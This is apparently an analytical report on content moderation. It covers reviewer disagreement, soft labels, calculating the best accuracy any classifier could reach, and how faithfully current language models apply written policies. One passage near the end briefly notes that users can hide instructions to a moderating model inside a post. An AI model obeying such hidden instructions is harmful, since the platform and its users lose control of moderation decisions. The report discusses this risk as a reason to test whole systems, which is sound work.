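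That may well be right, but the overlap is weak evidence for it. If one person highlights six words and another highlights seven, they need only three words in common to score 0.3. Pairs who chose the same label overlapped about as much as pairs who chose different ones (0.57 and 0.59 on average). If a post contains one slur, a worker who misunderstands the post or clicks the wrong button will probably still highlight the slur.

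The larger difficulty is that each post had only three labellers. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that a two-to-one split could mean that one person misread the post. Such mistakes alone could produce the headline figure. If every post had one right label and each worker independently missed it 20% of the time, labellers would disagree on about 49% of posts. That error rate is high, but perhaps not absurd for crowd workers, given how often those in the repeat experiment contradicted themselves.

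Small panels also miss real disputes. If competent reviewers are evenly divided on a post, three of them will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. Researchers call the share of competent reviewers who would say a post violates the policy the post's soft label. Two or three labels per post are enough to estimate average agreement over a large sample, but they give only a very rough estimate of any single post's soft label. Even with ten reviewers, the estimate for an evenly divided post is accurate only to within about 30 percentage points either way. A platform that wants to know which posts are contested should therefore pay for large panels on a small sample.

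In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had annotators explain their own disagreements. Three people read each Reddit comment within its thread and answered questions about whether it was toxic, whom it concerned and what it implied about them. Agreement looked poor, with Fleiss' kappa averaging 0.42 across six languages for whether a comment was potentially toxic and 0.24 for the kind of thing it implied. The annotators then reviewed their answers for 47 of the English comments, corrected their mistakes and classified the remaining disagreements.

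Many of the differing answers turned out to be compatible. One comment suggested that people were calling an earthquake God's punishment of Turkey, and it also criticised President Erdoğan for abandoning secularism. One annotator had recorded that harm had come to Muslim Turks, and another that Erdoğan had behaved badly. The comment implied both, but each annotator could enter only one main implication. Depending on the question, the three annotators had originally given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments. After they corrected mistakes and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. They called most of the remaining disagreements subjective, meaning that they read the comment differently but accepted each other's readings as valid.

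Agreement on a whole interpretation was much rarer. Schouten and colleagues found that the annotators matched on every answer for only 4% of the comments, or 43% with the same allowances. The annotators were also judging their own answers, so they may have been generous in calling them all defensible.

All three had already agreed that each of the 47 comments had a toxic implication, so the exercise left out disputes about whether a comment was toxic at all. Those are the disputes a platform most needs to understand, and in them "violates" and "does not violate" can't both be right. Two reviewers can give different but compatible answers when they remove the same post under different rules. A platform that compares only the rules they cited will record a disagreement, although either decision would have removed the post.

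### Who the reviewers are

The result also depends on who is on the panel. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues gave the same 25,500 news comments to three pools of American raters, who were African American, LGBTQ or neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment. The differences between pools were mostly statistically significant but small, and they went in both directions. LGBTQ raters were slightly more likely than the third pool to call a comment toxic, and African American raters were slightly less likely to call one an insult. The average toxicity ratings of two pools were at least a point apart for about 12% of comments. For threats, the figure was about 0.5%, probably in part because few comments contained any threat.

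Dutta and colleagues reanalysed those ratings to compare agreement across groups with agreement within them. Alpha for toxicity was 0.20 within the African American pool and 0.24 within the pool that was neither African American nor LGBTQ. Agreement between the two pools, measured on a similar scale, was 0.18. Dividing 0.18 by the geometric mean of the other two figures gives about 0.84, where 1 would mean that people agree as much across groups as within them. Identity made some difference, but most of the disagreement was within each group, as Chance and colleagues also found with reclaimed slurs.

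*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) qualifies this. It looked for patterns in four datasets of harmful language, allowing for some annotators being generally stricter and some texts generally worse. In two of the datasets, no single trait such as gender, race or age had a clear effect, but combinations of traits did. In one dataset, older conservatives tended to give lower ratings for hate speech and older liberals higher ones. In another, hateful words had more effect on the ratings of older annotators. The method is designed to shrink small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points.

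A very large sample can detect differences of that size. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed answers from 16,221 Americans about whether they would remove comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. For the same comments, they estimated that women would remove 33% and men 30%. The estimates were 39% for Asian respondents, 35% for Black respondents and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents would remove 33%, and other respondents 31%.

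Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by teams of 20 people drawn from the survey and measured how much it reduced the toxicity that each group perceived. As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Black users got the smallest reduction of any racial group even when the pool matched the American population. When decisions were made by majority vote in a panel of five, Black users got a smaller reduction than white users until Black reviewers made up about 60% of the pool.

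These effects are surprisingly large given that women and men differed by only three points, possibly because few people rated each comment, so a simulated moderator's own rating could make up much of her group's score. The direction of the effects is more believable than their size. Even a small difference in strictness matters to a platform, because over millions of posts it affects whose complaints the platform acts on.

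Like Chance and colleagues' annotators, the respondents had no policy to apply. Detailed guidelines might reduce these gaps, as they reduced overall disagreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. A platform could test this by giving its own policy to panels from different groups and repeating Dutta and colleagues' calculation. If people agreed as much across groups as within them, changing the mix of reviewers would have little effect on the labels.

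## Calculating the best score any system could reach

When reviewers disagree about a post, any system that gives it a single label will contradict some of them. A platform that knows how reviewers split on each post can calculate the fewest possible contradictions, and so the highest accuracy any person or machine could reach.

### From soft labels to the lowest error

A post's soft label, the share of competent reviewers who would say that it violates the policy, is usually written as η (the Greek letter eta). Suppose a platform scores its system by picking one competent reviewer at random for each post and treating that reviewer's label as correct. If the system answers "does not violate", it will be wrong with probability η. If it answers "violates", it will be wrong with probability 1 − η. The best it can do is choose the likelier label, which is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η),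 the smaller of the two. The average of this over all posts is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach with the information it receives:

Bayes error = average of min(η, 1 − η)

Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts of three kinds.

| Posts | Soft label η | Best label | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.01 | Does not violate | 900 × 0.01 = 9 |
| 50 | 0.4 | Does not violate | 50 × 0.4 = 20 |
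| 50 | 0.9 | Violates | 50 × 0.1 = 5 |
| 1,000 | | | 34 |

The best possible system would still make 34 errors on the 1,000 posts, an error rate of 3.4%, so the highest possible accuracy is 96.6%. The 50 contested posts are only 5% of the total but account for 20 of the 34 errors.

The formula is decades old, but Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, pointed out that anyone who has the soft labels can apply it without building a classifier or seeing the posts. An outside auditor could therefore estimate the ceiling for private messages without reading them, using only the reviewers' votes. If the soft labels are exact, an estimate from a random sample of 1,000 posts will be within about two percentage points of the true ceiling at least 95% of the time.

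The ceiling is usually higher than the rate at which two reviewers agree, although people often assume the two are equal. In the example, two randomly chosen reviewers would agree on 94.9% of the posts, while the best system would agree with a randomly chosen reviewer on 96.6%. The system does better because it always gives the more likely label, while a reviewer sometimes gives the less likely one.

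In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two inconsistent annotators and trained a model on their labels. The annotators scored an average F1 of 0.58 against each other, while the model scored 0.67 against them. A platform's AI may therefore still have room to improve even if it agrees with reviewers as often as they agree with each other. For this reason, *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates two ceilings from the same ratings, one for a model as good as a typical rater and a more demanding one for an ideal predictor of the group.

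The agreement rate sets upper and lower bounds on the best score any system could reach. If reviewers judge independently, the Bayes error is between half the rate at which two of them disagree and the full rate. Here they disagree on 5.1% of posts, so the Bayes error is between 2.5% and 5.1%.

### Why the best F1 is only 0.75

On average, a randomly chosen reviewer would label 74 of the 1,000 posts as violating (9 + 20 + 45). The table shows what happens as a system flags more posts.

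| Posts flagged | Violating posts caught (of 74) | Errors | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 with η = 0.9 | 45 | 34 | 96.6% | 90% | 61% | 0.73 |
| Those and the 50 with η = 0.4 | 65 | 44 | 95.6% | 65% | 88% | 0.75 |
| All 1,000 | 74 | 926 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 100% | 0.14 |

The most accurate system labels 966 posts correctly, but 921 of those are permitted posts that it left alone. Its F1 score is much lower than its accuracy because F1 excludes those 921 posts and is calculated only from the 45 correct flags and the 34 errors.

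The best system also depends on which score is used. A system makes the fewest errors if it flags only posts with η above 0.5, which leaves the contested posts up, but it gets the best F1 if it flags them too. F1 is twice the number of violating posts caught, divided by the number flagged plus the number violating. Flagging one more post adds 2η to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 whenever 2η is larger than the current F1. For a contested post, 2η is 0.8, which is above the current F1 of 0.73, but for one of the 900 harmless posts it is only 0.02.

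Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that the best threshold is half the best achievable F1, so the threshold here is about 0.37. The best label for a post under F1 therefore depends on the other posts in the batch. If the platform instead scores a queue of reported posts, with 500 posts at η = 0.9, 50 at 0.4 and 450 at 0.01, the best F1 rises to 0.92 and the threshold to 0.46. The system should now leave up the contested posts that it should have flagged before. The best accuracy falls from 96.6% to under 93%, because even the posts at 0.9 produce some errors and there are now ten times as many of them.

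A published score is therefore hard to interpret without the ceiling for the same metric on the same posts. A system with an F1 of 0.75 may be impossible to improve, while one with 96% accuracy may still make avoidable errors.

### Too few reviewers make the ceiling look too high

Nobody knows η exactly, so a platform has to estimate it as the share of a few reviewers who say "violates." Ishida and colleagues showed that this biases the calculated best score, even if the estimates of η are right on average. The table shows what can happen when three reviewers label a post whose true η is 0.4.

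| Votes for "violates" | Probability | Estimated η | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 43.2% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 28.8% | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 1 | 0 |

The estimated error averages 0.24, although the true figure is 0.40. The whole shortfall comes from the last two rows, where the panel happened to lean towards removal. The best label there is still "does not violate", even though two or all three of the reviewers voted against it. But the calculation chooses the label after the votes are in, so it uses the one the panel preferred and counts only the votes against that one.

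Three labels on each of the 1,000 posts would give an average error of about 2.5% and a ceiling of 97.5%, nearly a percentage point too high. The average estimate for a contested post is 0.24 with either two or three labels, so a third reviewer doesn't reduce the bias. It rises to 0.30 with five labels, 0.35 with ten and just under 0.40 with fifty. A platform that keeps only one label per post would calculate an error of zero and a ceiling of 100%.

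Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, proved that this method never overstates the Bayes error on average. They also showed that ten times as many labels cut the bias to about a tenth for posts on which reviewers lean clearly one way, but only to about a third for posts near an even split, where it falls with the square root of the number of labels. One test used 10,000 photographs, divided into animals and other things, with about 50 labels each. Their formula puts the bias there at no more than 0.28 percentage points, while the earlier formula by Ishida and colleagues allowed up to 56.

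More labels do not help if the soft labels are systematically wrong, as happened with the same photographs. Their official labels in effect came from people who had seen them at full size, but the people who supplied the 50 labels saw copies shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and were often unsure what they were looking at. Using their votes as soft labels gave a Bayes error larger than the 0.05% error rate of an existing image classifier, which would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible one. The votes overstated the real uncertainty about the official labels because the shrunken copies were hard for people to recognize.

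A platform would make the same mistake if it estimated η from hurried reviewers who saw only the post, then scored its system against an appeals panel that read the whole thread. Ushio and colleagues propose a correction that needs one trusted label per post, here from the appeals panel. The platform sorts the posts by their distorted soft labels, from lowest to highest. It then replaces those labels with the values that best fit the trusted labels without ever decreasing along the list, a method called isotonic calibration. Ushio and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of posts grows, provided the distorted labels put the posts in the right order.

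They also warn that calibrated soft labels can still give the wrong Bayes error. Soft labels are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the posts given a value of 0.3 really violate the policy. Suppose half of all posts violate the policy and anyone can tell which. A soft label of 0.5 for every post would be perfectly calibrated, but it would imply a Bayes error of 50% when the true figure is zero.

The condition about order could easily fail in moderation. If hurried reviewers consistently find jokes between friends more alarming than veiled threats, they rank the posts wrongly, and this correction cannot fix the ranking.

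### The disagreement deconvolution

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate this ceiling. At the time, the best published model scored 0.95 ROC AUC on a popular collection of toxic comments, yet people kept finding embarrassing mistakes in deployed systems. Gordon and colleagues thought that reducing several people's answers to one label before scoring hid disagreement. But scoring a system against every raw answer would count slips as disagreement, so their method tries to remove the slips and keep the real differences of opinion.

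1. Estimate how often people contradict themselves. The toxicity collection has 1.8 million comments and includes about 100,000 labels from people who labelled the same comment more than once. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability p each time, two of their answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). In one group of fairly divisive comments, people changed their answer 29% of the time, which makes p about 0.18.
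2. Recover people's stable answers. A stable answer (a "primary label" in the paper) is the one a person would give most often if they labelled the comment many times without remembering. If a share s of people have "toxic" as their stable answer, the expected share of "toxic" votes is s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p. Solving for s gives (observed share − p) ÷ (1 − 2p). A comment that six out of ten people called toxic becomes one that about 65% of people stably consider toxic.
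3. Build a new test set by drawing ten stable answers at random for each comment. A comment can now have both labels, in proportion to how many people hold each view.
4. Take an imaginary system that always predicts the majority label and score it against all these answers. It would get a perfect score on an ordinary test set, so whatever it loses here is due to disagreement.

Gordon and colleagues did this for three moderation-like tasks and two traditional machine learning tasks. When a dataset had no repeated labels, they estimated p from patterns in each person's labels for other items.

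| Task | Score | Against the majority label | Against stable answers | Against raw answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 100% | 62.6% | 49.1% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 100% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Which meaning of a word a sentence uses | Accuracy | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Accuracy | 100% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

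People nearly always agree whether "java" means coffee or a programming language, so the perfect predictor gets close to a full score on that task. It falls much further short on the three social tasks. The 91.1% for photographs is probably too low for object recognition in general, because it comes from the shrunken pictures that Ushio and colleagues discuss.

The headline result on toxicity, a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, compares two different systems. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) reported it that way. The 0.95 is a real model's score against majority labels, and the 0.73 is a hypothetical perfect predictor's score against everyone's labels. The perfect predictor's own score falls from 1.00 to 0.73. Gordon and colleagues also tested one real model both ways, and its score fell from 0.97 to 0.73.

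A system could exceed the ROC AUC of 0.73 that the paper presents as the maximum. ROC AUC measures how well a system ranks posts, but the imaginary predictor answers only yes or no. On the 1,000 invented posts, a yes-or-no predictor of the majority label would have a ROC AUC of 0.80. A system that reported η would score 0.93, because it would rank the contested posts above the harmless ones. The paper's precision and recall for the perfect predictor (0.77 and 0.49) aren't upper limits either. A system can raise its recall by flagging more posts, and the real model's recall was slightly higher, at 0.50. This objection doesn't affect the accuracy figures, because always choosing the majority label gives the best accuracy.

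The calculated score also depends on the estimate of how often people give answers that differ from their own stable views. When Gordon and colleagues applied their pattern-based method to the toxic comments, the ROC AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.81. They checked their main method on a small set of comments that some people had labelled at least three times, which gave a fair idea of those people's stable answers. The main method closed only 27% of the gap between the accuracy calculated from raw answers and the ideal figure. The true score of the majority predictor is therefore probably somewhat higher than they reported.

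Truly undecided people pose another problem for the method. If someone calls a comment toxic on three days out of five, the method counts "not toxic" as a full error, although Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that this person might accept either decision.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) supports the general finding but suggests that any single estimate is less certain. It combines a version of the same noise removal with several ways of correcting for small panels. For 10,753 texts, each labelled as offensive or not by five people, the lowest possible error was between 17% and 21%, and removing the estimated noise from the lower figure reduced it to 14%. The best possible accuracy against a randomly chosen annotator would then be between 79% and 86%.

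Inoshita's main data, on the emotions that comments express, had only about three annotators per comment, and the choice of method mattered far more there. One method implied that 38% of a classifier's errors were unavoidable, while another implied 103% for the same classifier, which is impossible and suggests that the method had overestimated the Bayes error. Inoshita claimed only that at least a third of the errors were unavoidable. A platform that estimates its ceiling from two or three labels per post should likewise publish a range.

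### What "irreducible" means

Gordon and colleagues call much of the disagreement in these tasks "likely irreducible" because people have different ideas of where harassment begins. But the Bayes error depends on what information the system gets, what the rule says and who the reviewers are, so it can change when any of these change. Inoshita defines the ceiling relative to particular annotators, guidelines, context and labels.

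More information can raise the ceiling on accuracy. Suppose the 50 contested posts are all messages like "See you at school tomorrow", and 40% of reviewers would remove them as threats. The platform then shows both the reviewers and the system what each sender has written before. Twenty of the messages come from strangers who have been following the recipient, and 98% of reviewers would remove those. The other 30 come from classmates, and only 2% of reviewers would remove them. The expected errors on these 50 posts drop from 20 to 1, which raises the ceiling on accuracy from 96.6% to 98.5% and the best F1 from 0.75 to 0.90. The senders' history might have changed nothing if the contested posts had been mild jokes about a haircut.

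Extra information cannot lower the best score any system could reach as long as the labels stay the same, because a system can ignore whatever doesn't help. If reviewers also see the information, their labels may change, and they could disagree more. For example, reviewers who thought a single message harmless might well disagree about it after seeing a long history of insults between two people who also call each other friends.

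Changing the rule can move the ceiling even further. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines raised agreement from 73.9% to 93.7%. The Bayes error lies between half the disagreement rate and all of it, so the best possible accuracy was between 74% and 87% on labels from people giving their own opinion, and between 94% and 97% on labels from people following the guidelines. The guidelines therefore removed much of the error that had looked irreducible. Gordon and colleagues' toxicity annotators had only a loose definition, so the low ceiling in that study is weak evidence about what a platform with an exact policy could reach.

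According to Stanford HAI, Gordon doubts that tighter definitions solve the problem, because annotators may suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. This objection is fair if the aim is to predict what users will think of a decision, but it matters less if the aim is to measure whether a system applies the policy, because reviewers are then supposed to set their own views aside. The highest possible score differs between the two aims, so a platform should say which one its reported score measures.

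Even the layout of the question can change η. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compares human labels of the same tweets under five versions of the task. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together, instead of separately, lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about six percentage points. This changed the soft labels, so a ceiling calculated from them would probably change as well.

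The ceiling depends on the choice of reviewers in the same way. The 40% who would remove each contested post might be different people every time, or they might always be members of one group who recognise an insult that others miss. In the second case, a panel drawn only from that group would unanimously remove all 50 posts, and a panel with no one from it would unanimously keep them. With either panel, the best possible accuracy on those posts would rise from 60% to 100%.

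### Predicting the vote

Most test sets use a majority vote as the ground truth instead of one randomly chosen reviewer's label, which also raises the best possible accuracy. The table shows this accuracy for the original 1,000 posts, with reviewers drawn from the same population each time.

| Ground truth | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen reviewer | 96.6% |
| Majority of 3 | 98.1% |
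| Majority of 5 | 98.4% |
| Majority of 101 | 99.9% |

A post at η = 0.4 gets a majority for removal about 35% of the time with three voters, but only about 2% of the time with 101. Larger panels make the vote more predictable, so a system given every soft label could score almost perfectly.

Small panels may explain some of the poor results on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of a small language model on HateXplain, in which three people labelled each post. One learned from the majority labels, one from the split of votes and one from each annotator's labels separately. All three matched the majority on 80% or more of the posts where annotators had agreed, but on only 55% to 58% of the posts where they had not. The researchers concluded that the labels on those disputed posts were never reliable and that better training would not help.

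A model that predicts the majority label 58% of the time when three reviewers split two to one may be close to the best possible score. If the wider population of reviewers divides 60 to 40 between two labels, the more popular label wins only 60% of these two-to-one votes, so no system could predict them with better than 60% accuracy. But the splits could also come from one person in five misreading a clear post, and three labels are too few to rule this out. In that case, the majority would be right 80% of the time and the models would have plenty of room to improve.

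People can be unhappy with the result of a vote even when that result is predictable. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) collected five ratings for each comment. Among comments whose median rating was "not at all toxic", all five raters agreed on only 28%. Some of the dissenters probably saw only slight toxicity, but a test set that kept only the median would record all of these comments as harmless.

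A larger panel does not reduce the objections in the 1,000-post example. A platform that followed the majority of 101 reviewers could truthfully report that its system was 99.9% accurate. But it would leave up nearly all of the 50 contested posts, and two in five reviewers would consider each of those decisions wrong.

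## Whether language models raise the ceiling

A language model that reads the policy could improve moderation in three ways. It could be more consistent than people, giving the same post the same label every time. It could apply the policy text more faithfully, including exceptions that a tired reviewer forgets. Or it could produce labels that satisfy people who disagree about what violates the policy.

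Only the last of these would overcome the limit set by disagreement, because when reviewers are divided, even a perfectly consistent model has to contradict some of them. Such a model can also be wrong, for example if it removes every photograph of a couple kissing. Consistency and fidelity bring a system closer to the ceiling. But models may also raise the ceiling indirectly by making it practical to use longer rules and more context, both of which can reduce disagreement.

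### What models do better than reviewers

In the talk that Iyer published, Willner was hopeful about language models because they don't have the physical limits of human reviewers. They don't get tired or bored, and in 2024 the largest could already take in hundreds of pages of policy, far more than people can use. They can also explain every decision, and Willner finds these explanations useful for correcting a policy whether or not they describe how the model reached its label. Policy writers can change a word and see the effect at once. He expects models to have biases, but thinks a fixed set of biases is easier to study than those of a constantly changing workforce.

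A model can also read a long thread or an account's history much faster than a reviewer, so a platform can give the model more of the context that disputed posts often lack.

The best evidence for long policies comes from Berlin and Swanda (2026), two researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products. For *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, they wrote detailed policies, which they call constitutions, for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines of criteria, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. For each category, six models labelled a sample of about 1,200 real ChatGPT conversations, once under a short definition and once under the constitution.

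The table shows how often five of the models disagreed with the sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, about whether a conversation contained harassing material. The figures are per 1,000 conversations, adjusted for the extra suspicious ones in the sample. The last model in the table is the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI designed to apply whatever policy it is given.

| Model | Short definition | Constitution |
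|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 66.2 | 6.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 29.3 | 1.9 |

The largest improvement in the study was 57-fold, for GPT-5.4 Mini when judging whether anyone in the conversation intended harassment. Part of this probably comes from narrower rules. The constitution excludes fiction with no real target and hostility towards the chatbot, and as few as 16 conversations in the sample counted as harassment under it. Models that flag very little have few chances to disagree, so a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa, would probably show a smaller gain.

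Berlin and Swanda also compared models with people given the same constitutions. On 392 conversations from another dataset, three people were not unanimous about criminal intent 30% of the time, and three models 8% of the time. For harassment the figures were almost equal, at 4.3% and 3.8%. When the human majority differed from the model majority, the people had often misapplied the text by filing a conversation under a neighbouring category or flagging a death threat with no identifiable target. The models therefore seem to have removed a good deal of avoidable error on non-violent crime.

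### Matching one person's verdicts

Optimism about these systems often starts from an early experiment by Willner. Within a week or two of getting access to GPT-4 in 2022, he and a couple of engineers at OpenAI had the model matching his decisions more than 90% of the time. They gave it a policy document that, he said, anyone in his audience could have read. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the experiment showed early on that a general model could follow a written policy without first learning from thousands of labelled posts.

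It also showed that Willner could put most of his judgment into words that a model could apply. That is valuable to a platform where one person makes the final decisions. But scoring a model against one person's labels doesn't measure disagreement between people. If Willner and an equally competent colleague would label 15% of posts differently, a model that matched Willner on 95% of all posts would match the colleague on between 80% and 90%.

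How closely a model can match one person's decisions depends on how consistent that person is. If Willner departed from his usual verdict 5% of the time, even a perfect model of his views would match only about 95% of his decisions. The score also depends on the mix of posts, because even a filter that flags nothing scores well when violations are rare. Willner did not describe the mix in the talk.

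### How faithfully current models apply a policy

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) is a demanding test of fidelity. It gave models 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies had about 16 separate rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all, and the hardest had a similar structure but used invented concepts that no model could have seen in training. The model had to name every rule that the conversation broke, usually five to seven, and no others. The table shows how often models got the whole set right.

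| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, judging one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

One mistake makes the whole set count as wrong, so these scores understate how well the models judged individual rules. A model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 16 right in 52% of cases. GPT-5.5 was therefore probably right about most individual rules. The last row shows that gpt-oss-safeguard had trouble mainly with combining rules, since it did far better on the middle level when the researchers picked out the relevant parts of the policy for it.

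A careful person would have avoided many of the errors. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to somebody else. Models also applied exceptions because one phrase resembled the exception's condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out. GPT-5.5 did better with more computing, and on a looser score that tolerates a few mistakes, its highest reasoning setting gained 5.5 points over a low one on the middle level and 14.5 on the hardest.

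Zhang and colleagues used other language models to write the policies and set the correct answers. Human experts who checked a sample agreed with more than 90% of those answers, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Developers have released stronger models since June, which would probably score higher.

In autumn 2026, Wang and Song (2026) reported a different failure in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*: models sometimes changed their verdict on a sentence when only the group it named changed. They filled 421 sentence templates from a hate speech test with the names of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants, and ran four inexpensive current models from Chinese developers. Each model scored at least 0.95 on the full test in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful posts caught and the share of harmless posts left alone. Yet the verdict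 varied by group on between 0.9% and 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model.

The models missed hateful statements most often when the targets were women. Hy4 Preview missed these statements 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 tended to describe a sentence like "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but the same words about another group as hatred of the group. The gap is hard to attribute to ambiguity, because the sentences were otherwise identical and the gap remained when the models were given a definition that explicitly protected people on grounds of sex.

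Models built specifically for safety work do not necessarily follow a policy better than general ones. Majumdar and colleagues gave Llama Guard, Meta's safety model, the Bluesky policy, and it scored an F1 of 0.24 on the random sample of Bluesky posts. The general model it was built from scored 0.44. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that an earlier Llama Guard put reclaimed and derogatory slurs in largely the same hazard categories. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found a similar weakness in image filters, many of which detect risky pictures but do not reliably change their verdicts when the policy changes.

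When the policy is stable, a classifier that never reads it can still outperform a model that does. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, trained such a classifier on about 167,000 records to detect 14 kinds of harm in chatbot conversations. It reached an F1 of about 89% on both users' requests and chatbots' responses, more than 10 points ahead of both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard. The comparison favours Iris, because its developers built the test and chose the policy that Iris had learned. But the result fits OpenAI's finding that a classifier trained on enough examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. On OpenAI's 2025 test with several policies at once, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

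### When the wording or the model changes

If a model's verdicts depended only on a policy's meaning, rewording the policy without changing its meaning would not change them. Palla and colleagues tested this with 2,115 playlist requests typed by users of a music platform. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, sorted the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating". The researchers gave it the same policy in several styles, including concise, wordy and bulleted versions and one with altered punctuation.

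The version with bullet points produced the most accurate labels and the wordy one the least accurate. The concise and repunctuated versions were almost equally accurate, at 78.97% and 78.90%, but they labeled some requests differently. Versions with similar overall accuracy can disagree often. Two versions that are each wrong about 21% of the time could disagree on as many as 42% of requests if they were never wrong on the same request.

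GPT-4o-mini is too old and too small to show how much wording affects current models. In 2026, Majumdar and colleagues gave a model more or less of Bluesky's policy and found that 95% to 96% of its verdicts stayed the same, which is more reassuring. The remaining 4% to 5% still matters on a platform where only 2.7% of randomly chosen posts are unsafe. But they added rules and explanations, which ought to change some verdicts, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of wording. A platform can measure that effect by rewording its policy and comparing the labels, much as Chakrabarti and colleagues did when they developed CoPE.

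*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk et al., 2026) argues that even a stable prompt would not give a platform full control. Developers train models to put the developer's instructions above those of the businesses that use the model, so a model may not follow a platform's policy when it conflicts with the developer's instructions. Users can also hide instructions to the model inside a post. The paper includes no experiment, but its argument is a good reason to test the whole system, including the developer's hidden instructions, instead of judging the policy text alone.

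Training is another source of arbitrary verdicts. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model and tested them all on the same texts. They repeated the experiment with a second classifier, keeping 16 of 20 versions.

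| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Versions compared | 35 | 16 |
| Texts on which at least two versions disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

Gomez and colleagues exaggerate the problem when they compare this to a judge who decides a third of cases by flipping a coin. The 34.2% includes texts on which 34 versions agreed and one did not, and it tends to grow as more versions are compared. The 8.3% is more informative for a user whose post goes through one classifier, because it is roughly the chance that another equally good version would have labeled the post differently.

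The texts were also hard to classify, and the published model was right about only 58% to 68% of them in three of the four test sets. But some conflicts arose on texts that human annotators had labelled unanimously, so ambiguity can't explain all of them. These classifiers were trained on labels and given no policy to read, and they were built on language models far smaller than today's. The experiment shows that equally accurate classifiers can classify the same text differently, but its percentages should not be applied to current systems.

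Human moderation is similarly arbitrary, since the decision on a post can depend on which reviewer sees it. If a platform replaces its reviewers with one model, that model's arbitrary choices apply to everyone. Two identical posts are then more likely to receive the same label, but a user who gets an unfavorable decision may get the same one every time she posts something similar.

### Posts on which people disagree

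Current models disagree with one another partly on the posts that divide people. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's full policy to Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, open models from Google and Alibaba, and examined posts that the two models labeled differently. Two of the researchers independently judged which model had decided better, and could also answer "both" or "neither". Their agreement had a kappa of only 0.27. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision just 40% of the time.

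A stronger model might therefore gain little accuracy on those posts. Other disagreements between the models had a clearer answer. When Gemma labelled a post "sexual" and Qwen labelled it "porn", the researchers preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of cases. A platform that treats every disagreement as proof of ambiguity would miss mistakes like these.

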